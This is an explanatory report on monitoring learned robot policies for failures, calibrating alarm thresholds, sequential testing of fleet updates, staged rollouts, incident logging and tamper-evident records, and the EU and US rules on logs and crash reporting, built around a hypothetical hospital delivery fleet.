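Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes a monitor called Sentinel. It runs two checks side by side because robots fail in at least two ways. Some become erratic, for example wavering between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Others consistently do the wrong thing or get stuck.

The check for erratic behaviour relies on the fact that many policies plan further ahead than they act. A policy might plan 16 movements, carry out the first eight, and then plan 16 more. Both plans cover movements 9 to 16, and they should roughly agree if the robot is working normally. The check has four steps:

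1. Each time the policy plans, draw a batch of possible plans instead of one. If left and right are both good routes, two single plans could differ a lot by chance.
2. Measure the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one over the movements that both cover.
3. Add this distance to a running total for the task.
4. Raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold set from successful runs.

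Because the distances add up, slight jitter that goes on for a long time can trigger the alarm as well as one large disagreement.

For the other check, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, along with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model answers "ok" or "failure". Agia used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which took 14 seconds on average to reply. That is too slow to stop a robot from hitting somebody, but acceptable for detecting that one is stuck. When given a single image instead of a video in one simulated task, the model classed every successful run as a failure.

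In simulated tasks where most failures were of the steady kind, the consistency check caught only 44% of the failures, while the two checks together caught 93%. Agia also tried Sentinel on a real mobile robot pushing a chair into place. Over ten successful and ten failed runs, it caught all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm. Ten failures are too few to show that it rarely misses one, since the exact bound for a test with no misses allows a true miss rate as high as 26%.

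### Newer monitors

The consistency check has done badly on some newer policies. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on π0.5, which is newer than the policies Agia used. In simulation, the check scored 0.48 at telling failed runs from successful ones, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Their own monitor reads the policy's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way from camera image to movement. They fitted a weighted sum of these numbers, using only successful runs, to estimate how much of the task remains. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, about 25% of it should remain after 15 seconds. If the estimate is still 60%, the robot has fallen behind and the monitor raises an alarm. The calculation takes 0.026 milliseconds because the policy has already produced the activations.

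A monitor that computes quickly may still warn late. In 600 simulated runs, with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor had caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. The robot has to fall behind before the monitor can detect the delay. On a real arm, the monitor scored 0.87 at stacking blocks but only 0.26 at pouring coffee beans, much worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans barely change the activations. But when they left pouring out of the training data, its score rose to 0.84. Each task had only 20 runs, so neither pouring score deserves much confidence.

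Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, also read the policy's internal numbers, but trained their monitor on failed runs as well as successful ones. Training raises the score of the most suspicious moment in each failed run above that of any moment in a successful run, so nobody has to mark when each failure began. On a real robot arm, the monitor reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm) of 91% to 97%, even on tasks left out of training. These figures are averages over thresholds meant to allow 15% to 25% false alarms, which would be far too many for a hospital.

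Both of these monitors need access to the policy's internals, so a hospital can't build one itself if the policy runs on a supplier's server. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only the camera images and the policy's proposed movements. One part scores the current image for signs of failure. Before the robot moves, the other part predicts the features of the image that would follow the proposed movements and scores them in the same way. *Foresight* (2026) uses similar predictions to detect failures in long tasks.

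Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on a pair of real robot arms doing three tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. The table gives counts from their simulated trials, where the false alarms are easier to see.

| Monitor | Trial | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, tested by Agia | Real robot pushing a chair | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds into the run |
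| Progress probe, tested by Bhardwaj and colleagues | Simulated arm running π0.5 | 64% | 5% | 60% of the way through the run |
| ReAP, tested by Liu and colleagues | Simulated arm running OpenVLA | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | 8% of the run before the failure began |
| ReAP, tested by Liu and colleagues | Simulated arm running π0 | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 | 4.5% of the run before the failure began |

The trials used different tasks, so the table can't show which monitor is best. The warning times for ReAP are approximate because an AI model estimated when each failure began. They are also averages over several threshold settings.

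A monitor's performance depends on the policy it watches. In the two ReAP rows, the same design flagged 28% of successful runs with one policy and 3% with the other. On OpenVLA, a monitor trained on π0's runs had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 77% for one trained on OpenVLA's own runs. A policy update can therefore weaken the monitor meant to catch that update's faults. The hospital fleet's supplier would have to retest the monitor with each of the 26 firmware versions a year, and whenever it retrained the policy on a server.

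### Setting the threshold

All these monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The usual method is conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from successful runs. Suppose the supplier records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the highest of those 99 scores. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold and raising a false alarm.

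Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 successful runs, and guaranteeing 0.1% requires 999. Agia had only ten successful runs for the chair robot, so the strictest possible guarantee was one false alarm in 11 successful runs. The hospital fleet completes 999 deliveries in half an hour, but somebody would have to confirm that they succeeded.

A monitor that computes a score many times during a run has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a normal run had a 1% chance of passing the threshold at each of 100 independent moments, 63% of normal runs would set off the alarm. Park and colleagues deal with this by calibrating on whole runs:

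1. Use some of the successful runs to find the average score μₜ at each time t, and the usual spread around it, σₜ.
2. In each of the other successful runs, find the largest value of (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ, where sₜ is the score at time t.
3. Choose h so that only the permitted share of these runs has a larger value than h.
4. In use, raise an alarm when sₜ reaches μₜ + hσₜ.

The threshold now rises at points where successful runs also look awkward, such as the moment of grasping.

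Combining monitors adds false alarms when any one of them can raise an alarm, as either of ReAP's two parts can. With OpenVLA, each part alone flagged 17% to 19% of successful runs, and together they flagged 28%. Requiring both parts to agree would have cut the false alarms from 21 to 6, but it would also have cut the number of failures caught from 62 to 41, out of 75.

### When the guarantee lapses

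The guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that it weakens when the surroundings or the operator's behaviour change, hardware wears or sensors drift; these are all ordinary events in a hospital.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a failure monitor for a real robot arm in familiar conditions, then tested it with clutter, different lighting and new objects. With the π0 policy, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.41, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. A monitor that always raised the alarm would have scored 0.73, since most of the runs failed. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration runs raised the score to 0.54, still below constant alarms.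 With another policy, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for constant alarms. Varying the training and calibration runs helped, but it didn't restore the guarantee.

Acting on the score can also invalidate the guaranteed false-alarm rate. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a high score made the robot replan sooner, so it produced more scores in suspicious situations than the calibration runs had contained. The guarantee therefore applied only when the scores did not affect the robot's behavior. A supplier whose robots slow down at a high score would need to recalibrate using runs in which they do so.

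Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia points out that guaranteeing the detection of failures would require failed runs for calibration as well.

### False alarms in the hospital fleet

Suppose that 0.1% of the fleet's 20,000 daily deliveries fail, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures and flags 1% of successful deliveries.

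| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed deliveries | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Successful deliveries | 200 | 19,780 | 19,980 |
| All deliveries | 218 | 19,782 | 20,000 |

Only 18 of the 218 alerts, or about one in 12, are real. Successful deliveries outnumber failed ones 999 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than real ones. The monitor's 1% rate is lower than any in the table of trials. At 5%, the fleet would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day.

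Whether 218 alerts a day are too many depends on how long each one takes to handle. If a remote operator needs two minutes to look at the camera feed and clear the robot, the alerts take about seven hours a day, so one person could cover all 500 robots. But with eleven false alerts for every real one, the operator might start to dismiss them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the same work takes 34 hours a day. Automating the first response would help. The robot could pause, take another picture and call a person only if the score stayed high.

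### Testing for a rise in failures across the fleet

Suppose an update doubles the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The fleet now has 40 failed deliveries a day instead of 20, but nobody watching one robot would notice, because a typical robot goes from one failure every 25 days to one every 12 or 13.

Running an ordinary significance test every day and raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 causes too many false alarms, because the 5% error rate applies to a single test. With a separate test on each day's data, a good firmware version has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in its 14 days. Testing the accumulated total each day doesn't solve the problem, because the chance of a false alarm still grows with every test.

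A sequential test allows the supplier to look after every delivery. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a likelihood ratio after each task. This is the probability of the result if the failure rate has doubled, divided by its probability if the rate is unchanged:

- After a failure, multiply by 0.002/0.001 = 2.
- After a success, multiply by 0.998/0.999, or about 0.999.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability the supplier will accept. If α = 0.01, the alarm goes off at a score of 100.

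If the failure rate has not changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 0.002 + 0.998 = 1

The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. A gambler who plans to quit at $100 still expects to finish with no more than $1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. This result is called Ville's inequality:

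P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the general form, and *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) stresses that the limit holds for all sample sizes simultaneously. The supplier can therefore stop for any reason, including an instruction from a boss, which *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) lists among the permitted stopping rules.

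The test's speed depends on how fast the logarithm of the score grows when the failure rate really has doubled. The average growth per task is:

0.002 × ln 2 + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999) ≈ 0.000387

The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605, and dividing that by 0.000387 gives an average of about 12,000 tasks. At the doubled failure rate, about 24 of those tasks fail. The failures double the score 24 times, multiplying it by about 17 million, and the successes divide it by about 160,000, which leaves just over 100.

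The fleet completes 12,000 tasks in about six working hours. One robot would need 300 days, by which time it would have run 21 firmware versions. Even a hospital with 20 robots would need 15 days, one day longer than a firmware version lasts. Only the supplier, or a group of owners who pool their records, can detect such a rise before the firmware changes. If the failure rate jumped to 1%, the same test would need about 780 tasks, which the fleet completes in less than 25 minutes.

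The test has to start when the change does, because the score falls while the robots work normally. After ten normal days, it would be so low that a doubling on day 11 would take another eight or nine days to detect. The supplier can restart the score with each firmware update. To catch unannounced changes, such as a new remote model, the supplier can start an additional score every morning. Each daily score has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the supplier should expect up to three or four a year.

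*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) points out that the 1/α threshold can be stricter than necessary. A supplier that commits in advance to a final task, such as the last one before the next firmware version, can use a lower threshold and detect problems sooner. If it continues monitoring past that task, the limit on false alarms may no longer hold.

A larger weakness is that this version of the test assumes tasks are independent and the normal failure rate is known. If a lift breaks down and ten robots miss their deliveries, the score rises about a thousandfold and probably sets off the alarm, although the update didn't cause the failures. The supplier can count the broken lift as one event, and can also compare the updated robots with others working in the same conditions.

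### Staged rollouts as experiments

A staged rollout releases an update to a small share of the fleet first, and widens the release only if the measurements stay good. Software companies call the first stage a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes it as a controlled experiment that assigns users to the new version at random. The company blocks the release if the new version does significantly worse. It also needs a sequential test, which can be checked as data arrive, because users in the experiment are exposed to any failures until it ends. Netflix has used such tests, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022).

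The robots without the update serve as a control group. If a flu outbreak fills the corridors with trolleys, both groups fail more often, but the difference between their failure rates still measures the update's effect.

Suppose the supplier updates a random half of the fleet. If the update is harmless, each failure is equally likely to come from either half. If it doubles the failure rate, two-thirds of the failures come from the updated half. A sequential test multiplies its score by 4/3 after each failure in the updated half and by 2/3 after each failure in the other. At α = 0.01, it needs about 81 failures on average to detect the doubling, which takes 2.7 days. The simpler test takes six hours, but it requires the supplier to know the normal failure rate in advance.

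If only 25 robots have the update, the same comparison takes nearly 13 days, so a small first stage rarely detects a subtle fault before the next version is due. It is useful because it limits the harm from serious faults while people wait for results. If an update made 10% of deliveries fail and staff didn't check the figures until the next morning, there would be 100 failures with 25 robots updated and 2,000 with the whole fleet updated. A sensible schedule might run the update on 25 robots for a day or two, then on half the fleet for long enough to detect a doubling.

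Measurements from before the update can speed up the comparison. In *Anytime-Valid Linear Models*, the delay before a video started on a device correlated at about 0.7 with the same device's delay before the test, so adjusting for the earlier delay removes about half of the variance. A robot supplier could do the same with delivery times or sudden stops. The adjustment would help much less with failed deliveries, because a robot that fails once in 25 days has too few earlier failures to adjust for.

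Unlike video players, robots also get in each other's way. An updated robot stuck in a lift also delays robots running the old version, so comparing the two groups makes the update look less harmful than it is. Running only one version in each hospital avoids this, but differences between hospitals then affect the comparison more.

Suppliers can apply the method to a remote model or its instructions only if they run the old and new versions at the same time, because an edit that reaches all 500 robots at their next task leaves no control group.

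### When nobody knows which deliveries failed

The tests above require data on whether each delivery succeeded, which a hospital often learns late or not at all. Dolin and colleagues address the same problem in medical AI that predicts diagnoses and risks. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after deployment.

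Dolin and colleagues suggest first testing whether the data have changed. The inputs may be different, some outcomes may have become more common, or the same input may now call for a different answer. The hospital tests whether performance has fallen only if it finds such a change, and then looks for the groups most affected. Testing the inputs doesn't require correct answers, so a hospital could track the brightness of the robots' camera images or the number of people in them. But if the pharmacy moves its drop-off point to the next door, the corridor looks the same and the robots deliver to the wrong place. Detecting that kind of change requires correct answers, so checks of the inputs should not replace occasional checks of the results.

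They also list ways to get more from each check, such as choosing the most informative cases. In the hospital fleet, a nurse who checked 200 random deliveries a day would find one failure every five days. Checking the monitor's 218 alerts instead would find 18 every day, but would reveal nothing about the failures the monitor missed. Each day, only two of those are among the 19,782 deliveries without an alert, so a nurse who checked 200 of these deliveries a day would take about seven weeks to find one. The supplier will learn the monitor's false-alarm rate within days, but may never have a good estimate of its miss rate.

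Another option is to use a substitute for the correct answer, such as the monitor's alerts. If failures double, alerts rise only from 218 to 236 a day because most are false, and dirty camera lenses could cause the same rise. Detecting a rise that small takes nearly 130,000 tasks, or more than six days, compared with 12,000 when the failures are known.

If nurses take up to two days to report a wrong delivery, the test should leave out the most recent two days, because counting those deliveries as successes would hide a recent rise in failures. It matters less if nurses report only half of all failures, as long as that share stays the same. But a new "report a problem" button on the robot could double the reports and set off the alarm even if the robot's deliveries had not changed.

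### What an alarm should trigger

In most trials of runtime monitors, an alarm does not change what the robot does, so the trials show that an alarm can come before a failure but not that it prevents one. Liu and colleagues only recorded the alarms on their real robot arms so that they could compare several monitors on the same runs. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, the simulated robot carries on after an alarm because the benchmarks include no recovery behaviour. Park and colleagues went further in simulation by having the policy propose several movements and carrying out the one with the lowest failure score. This raised the success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%.

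For a wheeled robot in an open corridor, the simplest response is to stop, save the recent sensor data for a later inquiry and call a person. In other situations, stopping is dangerous. A robot that stops in a lift doorway or in front of a fire exit blocks people who may need to get out. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power could drop a 40-kilogram machine onto somebody. A robot arm supporting a patient must not let go or lock in place.

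Designers therefore have to define a safe stop for each situation. A delivery robot might move out of the doorway to the wall, then cut power to its wheels. The policy that set off the alarm is a poor choice for carrying out the stop, since it may be the part that is failing. A simple, separate program on the robot would be safer and would still work if the fault were in the network or the remote model.

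An alarm from the fleet test should first pause the rollout. A pause does little harm and is easy to reverse, so the supplier can make it automatic. Returning the updated robots to the previous version is riskier, because the old firmware may contain a security flaw that the update fixed, or depend on a remote model that the provider has since shut down. The supplier should check for both problems before releasing the update, because there may not be time afterwards.

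If the cause is unclear, a person has to review the failures before choosing a remedy, because the test can't distinguish bad firmware from a moved ward or a change in how nurses report problems. Returning to the old firmware would fix only the firmware problem.

Stopping all 500 robots at once would strand blood samples and medicines in corridors, and hospital staff may no longer have time to carry them. If the robots are only delivering to the wrong rooms, they can finish their current tasks and accept no new ones, which would clear the corridors in about 15 minutes. If they are running into patients, they must stop immediately, and the hospitals need enough people on duty to collect the samples and medicines by hand.

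## Logs: what must be recorded to reconstruct an incident

After a robot hurts somebody, an investigator relies on witnesses and on whatever the robot and the servers recorded. Suppose a nurse loads one of the hospital fleet's robots at 14:04 and says, "Take these to the lab, but not through bay 4." At 14:07 the robot drives through bay 4 and hits a patient getting out of bed, who falls and breaks her wrist.

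### Working back from the collision

The robot hit her because its firmware was driving the wheels along a route that the remote model had chosen after reading the nurse's request. The investigator traces these steps in reverse and needs a record of each one.

| Record | Question that goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data from the camera, laser scanner and bumper | Could the robot have detected the patient in time to stop? |
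| Commands to the wheels, and their actual speed | Did the firmware never order a stop, or did the brakes fail? |
| Firmware version | Did the fault arrive with the last update, and which other robots have it? |
| Request to the remote model, and its reply | Did speech recognition lose the word "not", or did the model receive it and choose bay 4 anyway? |
| Remote-model version | Which model chose the route, and had the supplier ever tested it? |
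| Server settings, including the model's instructions | Had somebody edited the rule about entering patients' bays? |
| Operator actions | Did a remote operator take over, or dismiss a warning? |
| Synchronised time | Which of these events came first? |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends a similar list for AI systems that act on their own. It looks for causes in the system's design, its circumstances, and its handling of the task, which it divides into observing, understanding, deciding and acting. In the hospital, a failure at any of these four steps could have led to the broken wrist, and each would need a different repair: the microphone might have missed "not", the model might have misunderstood it, the model might have understood it but chosen the shorter route anyway, or the robot might have taken a wrong turn on the right route.

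They also want a record of every tool's state before, during and after the model used it. Here the tools include the hospital's map. If the map listed bay 4 under an old name, the model may have had no way to avoid the bay.

The log must record the model version that actually answered. If the provider reroutes requests for an old model to a newer one, a supplier that logs only the name it requested will record the wrong model.

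Clocks that disagree cause subtler mistakes. Suppose the robot's clock runs two seconds ahead of the server's, and a remote operator sends a stop command one second after the impact. The robot logs the impact at 14:07:16, and the server logs the command at 14:07:15. The combined logs make it look as if the robot ignored an order to stop.

Sending the nurse's request to the model again is not a reliable substitute for these records. A model that only occasionally misreads the sentence could easily get it right 50 times in a row, so correct replays don't rule out a misreading during the incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the temperature and the random seed, the number that fixes the model's chance choices. These settings help reproduce the original reply, though the calculation can still vary slightly between requests. If the provider has retired the model, nobody can replay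 the request, and the stored reply is the only evidence left.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which is about benchmark tests, argues that this text is especially important to keep because signs of unsafe behaviour often appear there before any action. A line such as "the nurse wants me to use bay 4" would save the investigator days. But Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, so it is better treated as a lead to check than as proof.

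### Records held by different companies

No single party has all of these records. The robot stores its sensor readings and wheel commands. The supplier's server has the instructions and the operator's actions, the model provider has its own record of the request, and only the hospital knows that it renamed bay 4 last month.

Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at NIST's workshops described difficulty logging across distributed infrastructure. According to research they cite, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every component at the same time. A supplier can reduce the problem by numbering each delivery and attaching that number to every message, so that the investigator can at least find the matching entries in each company's log.

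Finding an entry does not mean that a company can hand it over. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may block sharing too. (Who may demand the logs is a question for the section on audits.)

The companies also delete their records at different times. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage. If the patient's family complained after six weeks, a provider with a 30-day limit might have nothing left. The robot supplier therefore needs its own copy of every request and reply. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or would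 be more serious, which surely includes robots that move among hospital patients.

### Tamper-evident logs

The supplier may be liable for the broken wrist, and it also keeps most of the records. A tamper-evident log lets others check whether the supplier has altered them.

The method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, but changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same code. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the entry itself:

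hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones, which usually have 64 characters.

| Entry | Hash |
|---|---|
| 14:04:10 Model reply: go to lab through bay 4 | 9f3a |
| 14:07:13 Speed 1.0 metre per second | 27c0 |
| 14:07:14 Bumper contact | e41b |

If the supplier later changes the speed to 0.4, the second hash no longer matches its entry. Correcting that hash makes the third one wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

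A supplier with the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash in moments. To make such changes detectable, the robot regularly sends its latest hash to an outside party, such as the hospital or a timestamping service. Once the outside party holds e41b, the supplier cannot change any of the three entries without producing a different final hash. If all 500 robots sent a 32-byte hash every minute of a ten-hour day, they would send less than 10 megabytes in total, and the outside party would not receive any images or names.

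A match proves that the log is the same as it was when the robot made the deposit. It leaves several ways to cheat:

- With a deposit on every full minute, the supplier has 46 seconds after the impact to rewrite the entry. The robot can close most of this gap by sending an extra hash as soon as the bumper registers contact.
- If the supplier destroys the log, the deposited hash shows that a log existed but cannot restore it.
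- A faulty speed sensor, or firmware altered by an intruder, can put false readings into a perfectly intact chain.
- The chain contains no trace of an event that the robot never recorded, such as a bump too light for the sensor.

Numbered entries help investigators detect missing records. If the robot also writes an entry every second, even when nothing happens, a period when the recorder was off shows up as a gap. To find out what happened during the gap, the investigator needs a source outside the robot, such as a ward camera or the nurse.

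### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as storing the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". An investigator could plausibly do this for a program that worked through explicit rules, but it is too much to expect for a modern policy with billions of internal numbers, even if the recorder saved all of them.

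Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft standard, version 0.1, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it. The others hold operational data with both the recorder's time and the robot's own time. Comparing the two times would reveal the two-second error in the hospital.

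The draft suggests logging motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten. A robot moving at one metre per second covers two metres between motor entries and ten between images, so the log could easily miss the moment the patient stepped out. The recorder overwrites its oldest entries when full. At these rates, a recorder with room for 400 records would hold about 11 minutes, so staff would have to switch the robot off or copy the data within that time.

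The draft makes almost everything an investigator wants optional, including wheel commands, images, the robot's decisions and its version number. This is partly reasonable, because a robot without a camera can't log images. But a recorder could comply while storing little more than the time. The draft also has no dedicated field for a remote model, though manufacturers can define extra fields.

The draft's protection against tampering is weak. Each record ends with a checksum from a non-cryptographic function, which catches accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately alters a record can calculate a matching checksum. The draft's sample log shows another kind of error that a checksum cannot catch. The command "Run" appears between entries for 38 and 40 seconds past the minute, but its timestamp is 27.1 seconds, the same as that of the earlier command "Halt". This is presumably a copying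 mistake, but in a real inquiry, investigators would have to work out whether the robot had received two contradictory orders at once.

### Recorders in vehicles

Flight recorders date from 1958 and store more than 1,000 measurements on modern aircraft, according to Winfield and colleagues. Outside aviation, such recorders are most widely used in road vehicles, which have had a technical standard for them since 2004.

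A car's event data recorder saves measurements such as speed and braking from just before a crash. American rules long set this period at five seconds, and in December 2024 the road safety regulator adopted a rule extending it to 20 seconds. Neither period would be long enough for the hospital robot, which received the wrong route three minutes before the fatal impact.

Automated driving needs a second kind of record, one that shows investigators whether the person or the software was in control. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, requires a timestamped entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The software version in use at each of those moments must also be identifiable. This is a good model for the hospital fleet, where control passes between the robot, the remote model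 and a human operator.

A robot's log should record what the operator could see as well as what the operator did. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. If the log records only that the operator pressed start, investigators can't tell from it whether the video had frozen.

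### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has three articles on logs for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some safety-related uses. *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation using the system.

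The article doesn't specify those events. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database, the matching input and the people who verified the result. A robot's provider has to work out that the model version and the instructions should be logged.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, according to the appliedAI Institute. The hospital fleet would go through 13 firmware versions in that time. If an injury claim arrives a year after the incident, the logs may already have been deleted.

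These duties do not apply yet, and for robots they will come through a different law. An amending regulation of July 2026, also on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by existing safety laws. It also removed machinery from the Act's main regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Articles 12 and 19, but the amendment does not mention Article 26. A supplier of delivery robots can therefore expect a duty to keep logs, but the hospital may not get one under the Machinery Regulation.

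Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires records of safety software uploaded after sale to remain available for five years. For machines whose behaviour evolves as they work, it also requires data on the decisions of software-based safety systems to be kept for one year. Both requirements serve only to prove compliance to a national authority on request, so an injured patient could not rely on them to see the data.

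Engineers are still writing the technical standards for logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging, had reached its final draft by June 2026. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard. According to VDE, a German engineering association, prEN 18229-1 distinguishes changes inside a system, such as sensor values, from changes in its users or environment. A log that made this distinction might show that bay 4 had a new name. A third draft, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), deals with protecting machines against corruption of their software and data, and covers tracing logs and collecting evidence.

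### The privacy cost of recording

The most useful log for an investigator would be continuous video and sound from every robot. In a hospital, that would also record people undressing, crying and discussing their diagnoses, and nearly all of these people would be in places where no accident ever happens.

The EU's data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum gives organisations a legal reason to keep logs for that long, as datenschutz notizen points out, but they still have to weigh the retention period against the kind of data involved. Removing names isn't enough to make logs anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of a system's activities can help outsiders identify its users. For example, if an entry shows that a robot took a particular medicine to room 12 at 14:07, anyone with the bed list can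 identify the patient.

A sensible compromise is for the supplier to keep versions, commands, operator actions and wheel speeds for every task, and to treat pictures and sound differently. Most of the questions in the first table don't require pictures or sound, which are the most revealing data. Pictures also take up far more space. At a hypothetical one kilobyte every two seconds, the other records would take up about 3.3 gigabytes per robot over six months. One image every ten seconds, at the size in Winfield and colleagues' sample log, would take up about 200 gigabytes.

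One option is for the robot to hold only the last minute of video in a buffer and save it only after a trigger, such as a bumper contact or an alarm from a runtime monitor. If the hypothetical monitor from the previous section raised 218 alerts a day and each saved 90 seconds, the fleet would keep about five and a half hours of video out of 5,000 hours of operation, or 0.1%. The monitor would miss two of the 20 failures a day, and the robots would save no video of those unless something else triggered the recording. A button on the robot would let a nurse or patient save the last minute after a light bump that the robot didn't register.

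The buffer also misses causes that occur well before the trigger. The nurse spoke three minutes before the collision, so her words would be gone unless the robot had stored them separately. Saving the text of each request is less intrusive than saving a minute of ward conversation, but the text can't show whether speech recognition dropped the word "not". A robot could keep the few seconds of audio containing the request until somebody confirms the delivery, then delete them.

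Local storage keeps pictures off the supplier's servers, where one wrong permission could expose the whole fleet's recordings. It doesn't protect them from someone who breaks into the robot, and it leaves the evidence in a machine that may be damaged in the accident or held by a hospital with reasons to delete it. Storing the hashes elsewhere makes a deletion detectable but doesn't recover the pictures.

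Restricted access works with either kind of storage. The robot can encrypt its video so that opening it takes two keys, one held by the hospital and one by the supplier, and log each time someone opens it. But either party can block an inquiry by refusing to use its key, unless a court or regulator can compel it to.

If the log stores a patient's picture separately and puts only its hash in the chain, the supplier can delete the picture and the chain can still be verified. Removing a picture stored in the chain itself would break every later link. Somebody could recover short text, such as a name, by guessing it and comparing hashes, so the robot should mix in a random number before hashing and delete that number along with the text.

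The choice is harder in a home. Hospital staff may have seen the accident, but a person living alone may have only the robot's recording to show what happened. Continuous recording would also be most intrusive in a home, and the owner's consent does not cover a visiting friend or a carer. The best default is probably a buffer that stays on the robot, with the small record of versions and commands kept for every task. Some residents at high risk of falling may reasonably prefer more recording, provided they can see when it is on and turn it off.

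## The record of cars and medical devices under continuing supervision

Logs help investigators only if someone reports that something went wrong. US rules already require such reports for self-driving cars and medical devices, whose makers also change the software after release. Both sectors have enough history to show how quickly supervision after sale finds faults and which faults it tends to miss.

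### Crash reports for automated driving

No US federal agency approves driving software before a company puts it on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards and can require a recall. Since 2021, it has ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. NHTSA has planned a rule that would make the reporting duty permanent, according to Mondaq.

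The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company therefore can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that its software handed back control just before the impact.

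| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| More than $1,000 of property damage | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

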